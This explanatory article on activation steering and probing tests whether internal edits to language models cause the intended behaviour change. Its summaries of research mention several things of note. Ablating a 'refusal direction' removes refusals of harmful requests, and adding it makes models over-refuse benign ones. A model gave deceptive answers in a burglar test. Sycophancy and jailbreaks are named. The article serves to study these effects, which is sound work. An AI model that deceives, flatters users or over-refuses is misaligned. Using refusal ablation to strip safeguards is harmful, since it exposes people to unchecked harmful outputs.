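# Testing whether changes inside a language model cause the behavior they are meant to cause

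## From an internal change to a change in behavior

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and predicts how it continues. In between, it computes long lists of numbers. Anyone who can run the model on their own hardware can record those numbers, change them, and let the computation continue from the changed values. Researchers do this to understand models and to control them, for example to make a model more honest or less sycophantic (less inclined to agree with whatever its user believes). They usually find a pattern in the numbers that goes with a concept such as honesty, strengthen that pattern, and see whether the model's answers become more honest.

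Comparing a model's answers before and after a push on a pattern inside it isn't enough to establish why the answers became more honest. The researchers may have found the model's concept of honesty and strengthened it. But a push inside a network can change answers for many other reasons, and a pattern can accompany honesty without helping to produce honest answers.

### Activations and directions

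A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer computes one vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each token, called the token's activation or hidden state. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, edited a model with 7 billion parameters whose activations each hold 3,584 numbers. Each layer adds a contribution to the activations from the layer before, and the last layer's activation sets the probability of every possible next token.

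A single number in an activation seldom matches anything a person could name, but combinations of numbers often do. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to word vectors from 2013, in which "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman". That difference is a vector pointing from female to male. Researchers use the word "direction" for a vector in the space of activations that they take to stand for a concept.

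The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent concepts as directions. It is well supported for some concepts but false as a claim about all of them, since some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Lee and colleagues point out that finding a direction for one concept in one model is no evidence that there is one for another concept or in another model. Results also depend on which concept is tested. When researchers probed a small model that had learned the board game Othello from records of moves, they could tell black stones from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When they looked for "my stone" versus "your stone" instead, accuracy reached 99%.

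The survey also explains that "the model has a direction for this concept" can mean either that a simple classifier can measure the concept from the activations or that adding a vector can change it. Park and colleagues proved in 2024 that the two agree under a suitable choice of geometry, but their proof covers only the last layer, and steering for sentiment works best in the middle layers.

### The basic operations

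The most common way to find a direction is to subtract one average activation from another. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), for example, takes the average activation on prompts that a model refused and subtracts the average on prompts it answered. The result is a mean-difference direction for refusal.

Suppose a toy model has two numbers per activation, and its average activation is (2, 3) on honest answers and (−1, −1) on dishonest ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, and dividing by the length gives the unit direction $v = (0.6, 0.8)$.

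Probing reads the model's activations without changing the model. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, here honest or dishonest, from an activation. If we use $v$ as the probe, the score of an activation $h$ is the dot product $v \cdot h$, so $h = (1, 2)$ scores 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The standard measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a random honest case above a random dishonest one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

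In steering, researchers add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model runs:

$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 5$, the activation (1, 2) becomes (4, 6) and its score goes from 2.2 to 7.2. The score rises by $\alpha$ for any starting activation, because $v$ has length 1.

To ablate a direction $v$, researchers subtract the part of the activation $h$ that lies along it: $h' = h - (v \cdot h)v$. This turns (1, 2) into (−0.32, 0.24) and brings the score to zero. They can also ablate a whole component by fixing its output at zero or at its average over a dataset. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, prefer the average because zero is an arbitrary value.

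Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, a researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" and overwrites some activations with the saved ones. If "Paris" becomes more likely relative to "Rome", those activations carry information about the landmark. Ablating them would be a less specific test, because they may also encode which language the sentence is in or that it concerns a place, and ablation would damage that information too.

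Researchers can also build an internal change into the model permanently, by training on a loss that refers to activations. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, worked with pairs of prompts: a clean question, and the same question with a misleading cue, such as a user who says they like the wrong answer. They first tried patching. When they overwrote the activations on the misleading prompt with those from the clean one, at all layers and all prompt tokens, the small model Gemma 2 2B avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, against 49% without the patch. Patching a single layer gave 65%. They then trained models to produce the patched state unaided, by minimizing

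$$\left\| h_{\text{trained}}(\text{misleading prompt}) - h_{\text{original}}(\text{clean prompt}) \right\|^2$$

averaged over layers and over the tokens at the end that both prompts share.

### Four claims

Any operation that alters activations, including this kind of training, is an internal intervention. Such an intervention is meant to change an internal quantity, which is in turn meant to change the behavior. It is easy to mistake evidence for one of these steps for evidence for both, so it helps to distinguish four claims.

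- *The concept is readable.* A probe can predict it from the activations.
- *The internal measure moved.* The probe score, or some other number that researchers compute from activations, differs after the intervention.
- *The behavior changed.* The output shifted as intended, on a measure that does not use the probe.
- *The concept carried the change.* The output shifted because the named concept did, rather than through general disturbance or some other concept that moved along with it.

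Readability is the easiest of these to establish, and it can remain after the behavior is gone. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) discusses work by Shi and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning can make a model worse at expressing "I don't know" while probes still separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The paper reports similar evidence after reinforcement learning, in models that had come to give the same verdict on everything.

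When the intervention is steering, a shift in the internal measure can provide almost no evidence. In the toy example, the arithmetic of the edit alone raised the score to 7.2, and the score would have risen just as much in a network that did not use the direction. The measure becomes informative when researchers apply it somewhere they did not edit, such as a later layer, or to new prompts after training.

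Behavior can also change while the internal measure stays the same or moves in the wrong direction. Besides training on activations, Irpan and colleagues tried training on outputs alone, teaching models to answer the misleading prompt as they had answered the clean one. The two methods reduced sycophancy about equally, but in Gemma 3 4B, training on outputs moved the activations on the paired prompts further apart. Someone measuring only that distance would have thought the training was failing. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) found the same split across four methods. The three that target representations reduced one another's losses, while the one that targets outputs mostly reduced only its own.

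An earlier honesty intervention changed a model's behavior without changing the first internal measure the researchers checked. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues (2024) trained models to process prompts about themselves and prompts about another character more similarly, on the theory that this would leave less room for deception. In their test, a model had to recommend a room to a burglar, and pointing to the room with the cheap object counted as deceiving him. Deceptive answers from Gemma-2-27B fell from 100% to about 9%, but the distance between self and other activations in its MLP layers (one of the two kinds of component in each layer) was 0.527 both before and after training. The researchers then measured the other kind, the attention layers, where the distance had fallen from 11 to 7.67. Attention is arguably the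 better place to look, since the training acted on attention outputs. But they measured it only after finding no change in the MLP layers, which makes the result weaker evidence that self-other overlap reduced the deception.

Even when the internal measure and the behavior both change, the named concept may not be what connects them. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues extracted a harmfulness direction from the contrast between harmful and harmless instructions, and a refusal direction from the contrast between refusing and accepting. Steering along either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone could not distinguish the two interventions. The researchers therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed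 the answer to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which meant the model refused a request that it still classified as harmless.

Shih and colleagues tested whether steering puts a model into the state it would reach on its own. They gave models examples of a task with the answers shuffled, so that the task was no longer recognizable, and added a steering vector that restored correct answers. In one Qwen and one Llama model, the effective vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical difference between the activations on intact and shuffled examples. At full length, they produced 54% and 82% of the gain from patching in activations from the run with intact examples at every remaining layer. When scaled down to the length of the typical difference, they produced under 2%. The steering therefore restored correct answers without recreating the activation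 that the model normally has at that layer when it does the task.

In one case in the same paper, the change in behavior does pass through the internal variable. The researchers fine-tuned a model to track a hidden state through a series of moves, writing down each state as it went. They then edited the activation at one written state without changing the text. If the model computes from that activation, it should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so in 80% and 91% of cases in two versions of the task, compared with about 2% for edits in random directions. When the researchers swapped the next move, the result changed to match, which would not happen if the edit merely pushed the model toward a particular answer.

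### Association, intervention, counterfactual

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, and evidence from one level cannot by itself answer a question from a higher one. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply these levels to research on model internals. They ask researchers to begin by naming the estimand, the quantity whose exact value would answer their question. "Is this the honesty direction?" doesn't specify such a quantity, so a researcher could instead ask, "By how much does the rate of honest answers change, on prompts like these, when we add this vector at layer 20?"

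Their running example is refusal. At the level of association, the question is whether the probability of refusal given the activations, $p(\text{refuse} \mid h)$, differs from the overall probability, $p(\text{refuse})$. If a model refuses half of all prompts in a dataset but 95% of those with a high probe score, that is evidence that refusal is decodable from the layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, because an earlier layer might encode something else, perhaps the mention of a weapon, that affects both the probe score and the refusal.

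Intervention means setting the activation by hand and observing how the model behaves. In Pearl's notation, we compare $p(\text{refuse} \mid do(h := \tilde{h}))$ with $p(\text{refuse})$, where $do$ marks a value imposed by the experimenter. If refusals go from 50% to 90%, intervening on this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions. Joshi and colleagues draw no further conclusion. The result does not show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that it will still work against new jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into dropping its refusals.

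Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that ablating a single "refusal direction" suppresses refusal of harmful requests and that adding it causes refusal of benign ones. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues then found families of directions that have the same effect. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal. The directions differed, yet steering with them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. The original experiment showed that its direction controls refusal, but it could not show that no other direction does.

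A counterfactual question concerns one particular case, such as what change in the activations would have made the model refuse a prompt on which a jailbreak succeeded. An answer holds for that run but doesn't establish what would happen on other prompts. Joshi and colleagues add that answering such a question requires a model of what stays fixed while the activation changes, which ordinary patching does not supply. Because a network is a known program, a researcher can run the same prompt again with the edit in place to see what that edit would have done. But people usually want to know what would have happened if the model had judged the request harmful, and that depends on which edit amounts to such a judgment.

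Reading a concept from a model's internal state shows an association, and a change in behavior under steering shows an effect of the intervention. Neither is enough to show that the change happened through the concept. Joshi and colleagues call a working steering vector a "control handle", since it may mix several concepts and other vectors may work equally well. Whether the evidence can single out one explanation is the problem of identifiability. In their pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, roughly half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. That count is somewhat uncertain because it relies on the usual meaning of verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", which many researchers use loosely.

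### An imagined honesty intervention

Honesty is a good case for telling the four claims apart, because a model can assert something false even when its activations represent the right answer. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, steered seven models and tested them on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure. Their method did better than both no steering and single-layer steering on six of the models. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that three steering methods raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on the same benchmark from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%.

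A hypothetical team tries something similar with 200 prompts that pressure a model to lie. The model answers 108 of them (54%) honestly. A probe at layer 40 separates honest from dishonest answers with an AUROC of 0.95, so honesty can be read from the activations there. The team then adds an honesty direction at layer 20, but the probe's average score rises only from 0.40 to 0.41 because the layers in between cancel nearly all of the edit's effect. Real networks also partly compensate for edits. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which backup components made up for about 70% of the effect lost after an ablation.

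When the team strengthens the intervention, the probe's score at layer 40 rises to 0.85, but the number of honest answers only rises from 108 to 110. Perhaps the probe had learned to detect prompts that ask for a lie, which predicts lying very well, while the parts of the network that produce the answer use other information.

Steering with a direction derived from better examples raises honest answers to 156 of 200, or 78%. The target behavior has changed, and on these prompts the steering looks successful. A second test uses 100 prompts in which the user asks the model to affirm claims that it treats as true when asked neutrally. The model affirms 96 of them without steering but only 55 with it. The vector has made the model more likely to contradict the user. The original 200 prompts could not reveal this, because on every one of them the honest answer also contradicted the user.

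## Reading a concept and changing it are different tasks

A probe that has learned the wrong concept, as the imagined team's may have, is a poor guide to steering. Even a probe that tracks the right concept can give a poor steering direction, because the direction that best separates two groups of activations depends on the noise within each group as well as the difference between them. Steering along that direction shifts the activations in ways that reflect both.

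### The Fisher discriminant and the mean difference

Let $\Delta\mu$ be the difference between the mean activations on honest and dishonest answers. The within-class covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes how much each number in the activation varies within each group and how the numbers vary together.

A probe $w$ gives an activation $h$ the score $w^\top h$. The two groups' average scores differ by $w^\top \Delta\mu$, and the scores within a group have variance $w^\top \Sigma w$. A good probe makes the gap large compared with the spread, so we want the $w$ that maximizes

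$$J(w) = \frac{(w^\top \Delta\mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma w}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $(w^\top \Sigma w)\,\Delta\mu = (w^\top \Delta\mu)\,\Sigma w$. The factors in parentheses are plain numbers, so $\Sigma w$ must point along $\Delta\mu$. If $\Sigma$ has an inverse, then

$$w \propto \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu.$$

This is the Fisher discriminant. When both groups follow Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions with the same covariance, no other score has a higher AUROC. The discriminant points in the same direction as the mean difference if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Otherwise, it usually tilts from the mean difference toward directions with less noise.

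A toy model shows how much this can matter. Its activations have two numbers, each with variance 1 and with a correlation of 0.9 between them. Honest answers are higher by 1 on the first number and no different on the second, and the model's tendency to answer honestly is simply the sum $h_1 + h_2$:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta\mu = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1}\Delta\mu = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -0.9 \end{pmatrix}.$$

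Scaled to length 1, the discriminant is (0.74, −0.67). Its second entry is negative because the second number, which carries no information about honesty by itself, shares most of its noise with the first. Subtracting 0.9 times the second number from the first cancels the shared noise, which reduces the variance from 1 to 0.19 and leaves the gap between the groups at 1. For Gaussian groups, AUROC is $\Phi(\text{gap}/(\sqrt{2}\cdot\text{standard deviation}))$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. This gives 0.76 for the mean difference and 0.95 for the discriminant.

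Steering with a step of length 1 along the mean difference raises $h_1 + h_2$ by 1. The same step along the discriminant, which is a much better probe, raises $h_1$ by 0.74 but lowers $h_2$ by 0.67, so the behavior moves by only 0.07, or 7% as much.

The algebra doesn't guarantee that the mean difference steers better than the discriminant. If the behavior depended on $h_1 - h_2$, a step along the discriminant would move it by 1.41, while a step along the mean difference would move it by only 1. We computed the probe from activations and labels alone, which don't show how later layers use those activations, so we need an experiment to find out which direction steers better.

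### Where probing and steering work best

The comparison between the two directions isn't new. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, cite work by Li and colleagues from 2023 and by Marks and Tegmark from 2024, in which the mean difference could steer better than a trained probe. Those studies compared two fixed directions. Sadeghi and Becker instead built a continuous family running from one to the other:

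$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. As $\lambda$ grows, the noise structure matters less and $w_\lambda$ approaches the mean difference. As it shrinks, $w_\lambda$ approaches the discriminant. In the toy model, $\lambda = 1$ gives the direction (0.91, −0.41), which has an AUROC of 0.87 and moves the behavior by 0.50, so it lies between the extremes on both counts. Real models need some $\lambda$ anyway, because researchers have fewer examples than there are numbers in an activation, and a covariance matrix estimated that way has no inverse.

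Sadeghi and Becker used three models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B) and two main concepts, truthfulness and sentiment. For truthfulness, they measured the steering effect as the change in the model's preference for the true answer over the best false one. For sentiment, they measured the shift toward positive words after a review followed by "Overall, the experience was". A stronger push along any direction also changes more of the model's other output, so they compared all directions at strengths that had the same small side effect on neutral text (a KL budget).

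In all six combinations of model and concept, the best probe used a $\lambda$ near the average noise variance and had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with only 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. Steering worked best with $\lambda$ between 10 and 316 times the average noise variance, which gives a direction much closer to the mean difference. On truthfulness, the direction near the best probe had 21–64% of the mean difference's steering effect. The contrast was clearest in Gemma, where the mean difference for truthfulness steered the model even though its AUROC as a probe was 0.596, barely better than guessing.

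A simple calculation explains most of this. It assumes that only the part of a push along the mean difference changes the behavior. Directions at the probe end have a cosine of 0.25–0.46 with the mean difference, so a push of the same length moves the model only a quarter to a half as far along it. These directions also cause smaller side effects per unit of length, but under a fixed limit on side effects, researchers can push only 1.3–1.5 times as hard, which doesn't make up for the loss. The calculation correctly predicted where steering would work best in all six cases, though it underestimated the effect of some intermediate directions.

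The researchers then repeated the comparison at ten layers per model. For probing and steering separately, they found the range of directions that performed within one standard error of the best, then checked whether the steering range lay further toward the mean difference than the probing range. It did in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, and in 55 of those the two ranges didn't overlap. The exception was an early layer of LLaMA where the mean difference did not steer truthfulness.

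The amount of steering effect a researcher loses by using a good probe is less stable. For sentiment, the best probe at first steered about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction beat both by a wide margin. But the probe worked from long passages of reviews, while the steering prompts contained only their first 24 words. When the two texts matched, the direction near the best probe fell to 22–54% of the mean difference's effect, and the advantage of intermediate directions disappeared in two of the three models. For truthfulness, matching the texts had the opposite effect in Gemma, where the direction near the best probe now steered 30% better than a weakened mean difference. For a third concept, "unknown", which was meant to make models say "I don't know", the probe steered nearly as strongly as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. These results show that the best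 directions for reading and steering differ for truthfulness and sentiment, but not that a probe direction always steers badly. The truthfulness tests also measured a change in preference between answers, which need not change the answer the model gives.

Probes and steering directions also transfer between models by different rules. Suppose model B computes the same activations as model A except that the first number is twice as large. A push of 1 on that number in A corresponds to a push of 2 in B, but a probe that gives the number a weight of 1 in A needs a weight of one half in B to produce the same score. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their models on neutral text and transferred each kind of direction by its own rule. Gemma's mean difference had 62–81% of the effect of the other models' own mean differences when transferred by the steering rule, and almost none when transferred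 by the probe rule.

When each direction was transferred by the rule suited to it, probes kept 81–91% of the receiving model's above-chance AUROC, while mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The probe kept a larger share in 11 of 12 cases. Part of that difference comes from the scale, because AUROC changes little near its ceiling. On a scale without that ceiling, the probe kept more in 9 of 12 cases. The maps also fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, and all 12 cases come from the same three models. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the criteria the researchers had set in advance.

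### A readable variable without a steering effect

A probe can read a variable almost perfectly from early in training, even though the variable still gives no control over the model's behavior at the end of training. Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, studied the Pythia models, a public suite with saved copies from throughout training. The experiment covered 48 cells: six model sizes, from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, at eight points in training each. Xun trained probes to read a target variable in four kinds of controlled task, added the probe's direction to the activations, and measured the change in the model's preference for the right answer. For comparison, Xun also added random directions of the same length.

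The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 at every model size from step 1,000 of 143,000 onward. Steering had no detectable effect in 43 of the 48 cells, meaning its result fell within two standard deviations of the random edits. In four of the other five cells, all within the first 2,000 steps, steering toward the right answer made it less likely. The one positive result appeared in the largest model at step 8,000 and was gone by step 16,000. It is weak evidence that steering worked, because chance alone would put about two of the 48 results outside that range.

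During training, the typical size of the activation's component along the probe direction grew 57-fold in the largest model, from 0.038 to 2.16. The activations therefore represented the variable more and more strongly, but changing it there had almost no effect on the answer.

However, failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there was none. In the two largest models, a random edit typically moved the answer score by about 0.03, while the largest effect along a probe direction anywhere in the study was 0.016, so the experiment couldn't have detected an effect of that size in those models. Xun also steered only along the probe direction, not the mean difference. Given Sadeghi and Becker's results, some of these cells might have responded to a better direction. A repeat on two sizes of another open model, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction but with smaller differences. Under rules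 Xun had set in advance, a replication with fewer than three sizes could count as "weak" at most.

### Encoded is not the same as used

At training step 1,000, the largest Pythia model's own answer scores separated right from wrong with an AUROC of 0.52, barely better than guessing, while the probe was already near perfect. Perhaps the probe was detecting information that is easy to recover from the prompts, long before the model had learned to use it. Researchers have worried about such high probe scores since well before steering became popular.

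Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, asked how much of a probe's accuracy comes from the probe's own capacity to learn. To test probes that predict each word's part of speech, they created a control task by giving every distinct word a random tag and training the same kind of probe on those tags. Since the tags mean nothing, the probe can only memorize them. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. They found that on part-of-speech tagging, linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy.

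The control has a weakness because a random tag depends only on the word, so activations that identify the word also determine its tag. The probing method in *Probing via Prompting* (2022) scored 74% on such a control, only 20 points below its accuracy on real tags. By that measure, it was the least selective method in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested the opposite. In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) objected that the control doesn't resemble language, because "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has the same tag in a control task, which rewards pure memorization.

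Researchers still use the idea, but they fit the controls to the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tests probes that predict which activations from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels among activations at the same position. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in another.

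Even a perfectly selective probe may read a property that the model doesn't use. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed a property, such as part of speech, from the activations of the language model BERT and measured how its word predictions changed. If the model relies on the property, removing it should make the predictions worse. They found that high probe performance did not mean the model used the property for its predictions.

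Ablating the best probe's direction is not enough to remove a property. In the toy model, the groups still differ along the remaining axis after the discriminant is ablated, and a new probe would reach an AUROC of 0.63 there. Ablating the mean difference makes the group averages identical and lowers the best linear probe's AUROC to 0.50. A researcher who ablated only the discriminant and saw no change in behavior might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept, even though much of it remained.

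### What predicts whether steering works

If a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to where steering will succeed, researchers need another measure. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, used one based on the model's output. A language model turns its last activation into word probabilities with a fixed matrix, the output projection. Researchers can apply the same matrix to an activation from an earlier layer and see which word gets the highest probability, a technique known as the logit lens. Billa's measure is the share of prompts on which the right word ranks first.

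The toy model shows why it might predict steering. The output there is $h_1 + h_2$, the dot product of the activation with (1, 1), so adding a steering vector changes the output by exactly that vector's dot product with (1, 1). This holds only approximately in a real model, but a vector that the output projection maps to the target word should make that word more likely.

Billa tested 24 concepts, each with two possible answers, on five models. The measure's highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect (1 means identical order). A trained probe's accuracy was a poor guide to steering. On Gemma-2-2B, it exceeded 93% at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In another test on that model, a vector meant to turn London into Paris had no effect at the middle layer, a common default choice. When the vector was applied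 at layer 22 of 26, the model completed "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

Part of the correlation comes from concepts for which both the measure and the steering effect are near zero. Without those, it drops to about 0.5 on two of the smaller models but stays at 0.84 or above on the other three. Billa also had to control the format of the tasks, because the correlation across the original, more varied families, such as arithmetic and geography, was 0.18 and not significant. A concept can also score well when steering has little room to raise its probability. Steering toward "she" did little because the model already gave that word a probability of about 0.4.

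Every answer in these tests was a single word, and it isn't clear that the measure would identify the right layer for something like truthfulness. In Billa's main tests, the logit lens detected nothing in roughly the first 70% of the layers. The effect of Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness steering was strongest between about a third and halfway through the network and faded toward zero near the end in LLaMA and Gemma.

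Another possible predictor of steering success is how well the two groups of training examples separate, but two studies conflict on this. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, from personality traits to impressions of Marie Curie, and had GPT-4.1 score how strongly the answers showed each one. The gap between positive and negative examples had a correlation of −0.045 with those scores, which is indistinguishable from zero. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets and found that better separation predicted larger effects. Steering also tended to backfire on fewer questions when separation was better, and the share of questions where it backfired ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

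The two studies measured separation differently. Bas and Novak used the raw gap between the groups (they describe it in one place as a gap in activations and in another as a gap in trait scores). Braun projected the activations onto the mean difference and divided the gap by the standard deviation within the groups, a ratio written $d'$. If two behaviors both have a gap of 4, but the standard deviation is 1 for the first and 8 for the second, $d'$ is 4 for the first and 0.5 for the second. The second behavior's groups overlap heavily, and the average difference describes few individual examples well. Braun found the same pattern with a more direct measure. Steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of examples pointed in similar directions.

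Braun's result is compatible with the finding that the best-separating direction isn't the best one for steering. Braun compared different behaviors, always steering with the mean difference, while Sadeghi and Becker compared different directions for the same behavior. Braun also measured separation along the discriminant and along a trained probe, and even a hard-to-steer dataset separated completely along both. This is unsurprising, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to fit the directions. With 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe can almost always separate 1,000 examples perfectly, even with random labels, which is the problem that control tasks address.

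Noise in a small sample also inflates the raw gap, making the mean difference longer without making it more accurate. As Bas and Novak added examples, the gap shrank while steering improved, which they illustrate with a "vegan" persona. They also measured a different outcome from Braun. They correlated the gap with the trait score of the steered answers, so a trait the model shows without steering counts as a success, whereas Braun measured how much steering changed the preference between two answer letters. Computing $d'$ for the 50 behaviors and subtracting the unsteered scores would show which of these differences produces the conflict.

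## Cases where strong probe results did not change behavior

Researchers who study model internals often hope that a model that gives a wrong answer still represents the right one, and that they can correct the mistake by strengthening that representation. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on medical triage, where a missed emergency can be fatal.

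### A near-perfect probe for medical hazards

The test set contained 400 short patient cases. A physician wrote half of them, and the other half were real messages from patients on Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people with low incomes. Physicians found a hazard, such as a drug interaction or a risk of suicide, in 144 cases. The open model Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct gave free-text advice on each case. A program counted a hazard as detected if the advice contained a phrase from a fixed list, such as "call 911" or "call your doctor".

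By this count, Qwen detected 65 of the 144 hazards (a sensitivity of 45.1%) and left 84.4% of the harmless cases unflagged (its specificity). A linear probe on layer 23 activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982. Basu and colleagues call the difference of 53 percentage points between the probe's AUROC and Qwen's sensitivity a gap between knowledge and action, and they tried four methods to close it.

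One method used a different model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts that researchers can set by hand. The team set the 20 concepts most associated with each type of hazard. For Qwen, they trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of features from a large dictionary, ideally with only a few features active at once. They fixed the 20 features most associated with hazards at their average level on detected hazards. The team called the remaining two methods "activation patching" and a "truthfulness separator vector", but both steer with the mean difference in activations between detected and missed hazards, at neighboring layers.

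| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost | Random control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts (Steerling-8B) | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 | 26 corrected, 29 lost |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 | 0 corrected, 0 lost |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 1 | 6 of 79 | 6 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 | none reported |
| Steering at layer 23, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 | 7 corrected, 7 lost |
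| Steering at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 | not completed |

Even the best result left 76% of the missed hazards uncorrected. Basu and colleagues suggest that steering a model while it runs has fundamental limits.

### How large is the gap?

Subtracting a sensitivity from an AUROC doesn't give a meaningful quantity. Sensitivity depends on how readily a model flags cases, so a model that flagged every case would have a sensitivity of 100% even if it couldn't tell them apart. AUROC measures only how well a score ranks cases. For a yes-or-no answer, AUROC equals the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is 0.65 for Qwen.

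Used as a yes-or-no classifier, the probe was 96.25% accurate, with 15 errors in 400 cases. Even if all 15 were missed hazards, the probe would have found 129 of the 144 hazards, or about 90%, so it did better than Qwen's answers as the program scored them.

The phrase list explains much of the remaining difference. The prompt told Qwen it was helping a care coordinator, so Qwen would naturally advise contacting the patient's provider, but the list doesn't include that advice. A refined list raises Qwen's sensitivity to 72.9% and reduces missed hazards from 79 to 39. The gap is then between 17 and 27 points, depending on how the probe's 15 errors divide between missed hazards and false alarms, and ignoring any difference in false alarms. The original list also counts "routine follow-up" as a miss, although the prompt offers it as a possible action. In addition, 21 of the hazards concern privacy,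 and an urgent call to a doctor isn't obviously the right response to those.

Some of the remaining gap between probe results and behavior may depend on the model's decision threshold. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) found that a lack of instructions on how to weigh missed emergencies against false alarms could explain much of a deployed triage tool's unsafe behavior. Plain-language instructions on how to weigh them shifted the answers of capable models.

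The probe's score also needs a closer look, because hazards make up 132 of the 200 physician-written cases but only 12 of the 200 real messages. A classifier that recognized nothing but the source would put 132 of 144 hazards and 188 of 256 harmless cases on the correct side, for an AUROC of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\tfrac{132}{144} + \tfrac{188}{256}\right) = 0.83.$$

However, the source of the cases can't fully explain the probe's AUROC of 0.982. Pairing each hazard with each harmless case gives 144 × 256 = 36,864 pairs, and the probe ranks about 680 of them wrongly. Even if all of these errors fell among the 8,976 pairs in which the physician wrote both cases, the probe's AUROC on those pairs would still be about 0.92.

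But the label may be predictable from the wording of the cases. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.964 at layer 0, where the model has done little processing. It used the average activation over all the words in a case, which at that layer mostly reflects which words the case contains. The study has no baseline classifier that uses only word counts, so it is unclear how much of the score requires other information.

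### Did the interventions test the probe?

The steering direction came from comparing detected hazards with missed ones, and its cosine similarity with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases was only 0.50. None of the four methods steered along that second direction or along the probe's direction. The edits changed the activation at the last token, while the probe used the average activation over all tokens.

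The phrase list determined which hazards counted as missed, so it also shaped the steering direction. Basu and colleagues argue that the list applies equally to steered and unsteered answers, so it doesn't bias the comparison. But steering can't correct advice that was already right, and the direction may partly encode whether the advice is addressed to the patient or the coordinator.

The team computed the steering directions from the same 65 detected and 79 missed hazards it used to test them. This favors steering, so its failures are more convincing and its successes less so. At layer 23, the two groups' average activations differed by 0.97 standard deviations along the direction. Random labels would produce about the same difference if Qwen's 3,584-dimensional activations varied equally along just 34 independent directions, since $\sqrt{34\,(1/65 + 1/79)} \approx 0.98$.

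Even so, strong steering (strength 5) along the layer-23 direction corrected 10 more hazards than it lost, while steering along a random direction lost 6 more than it corrected. The paper gives no false-alarm rate for the 256 harmless cases under steering, so Qwen may just have become more likely to recommend urgent care for everyone.

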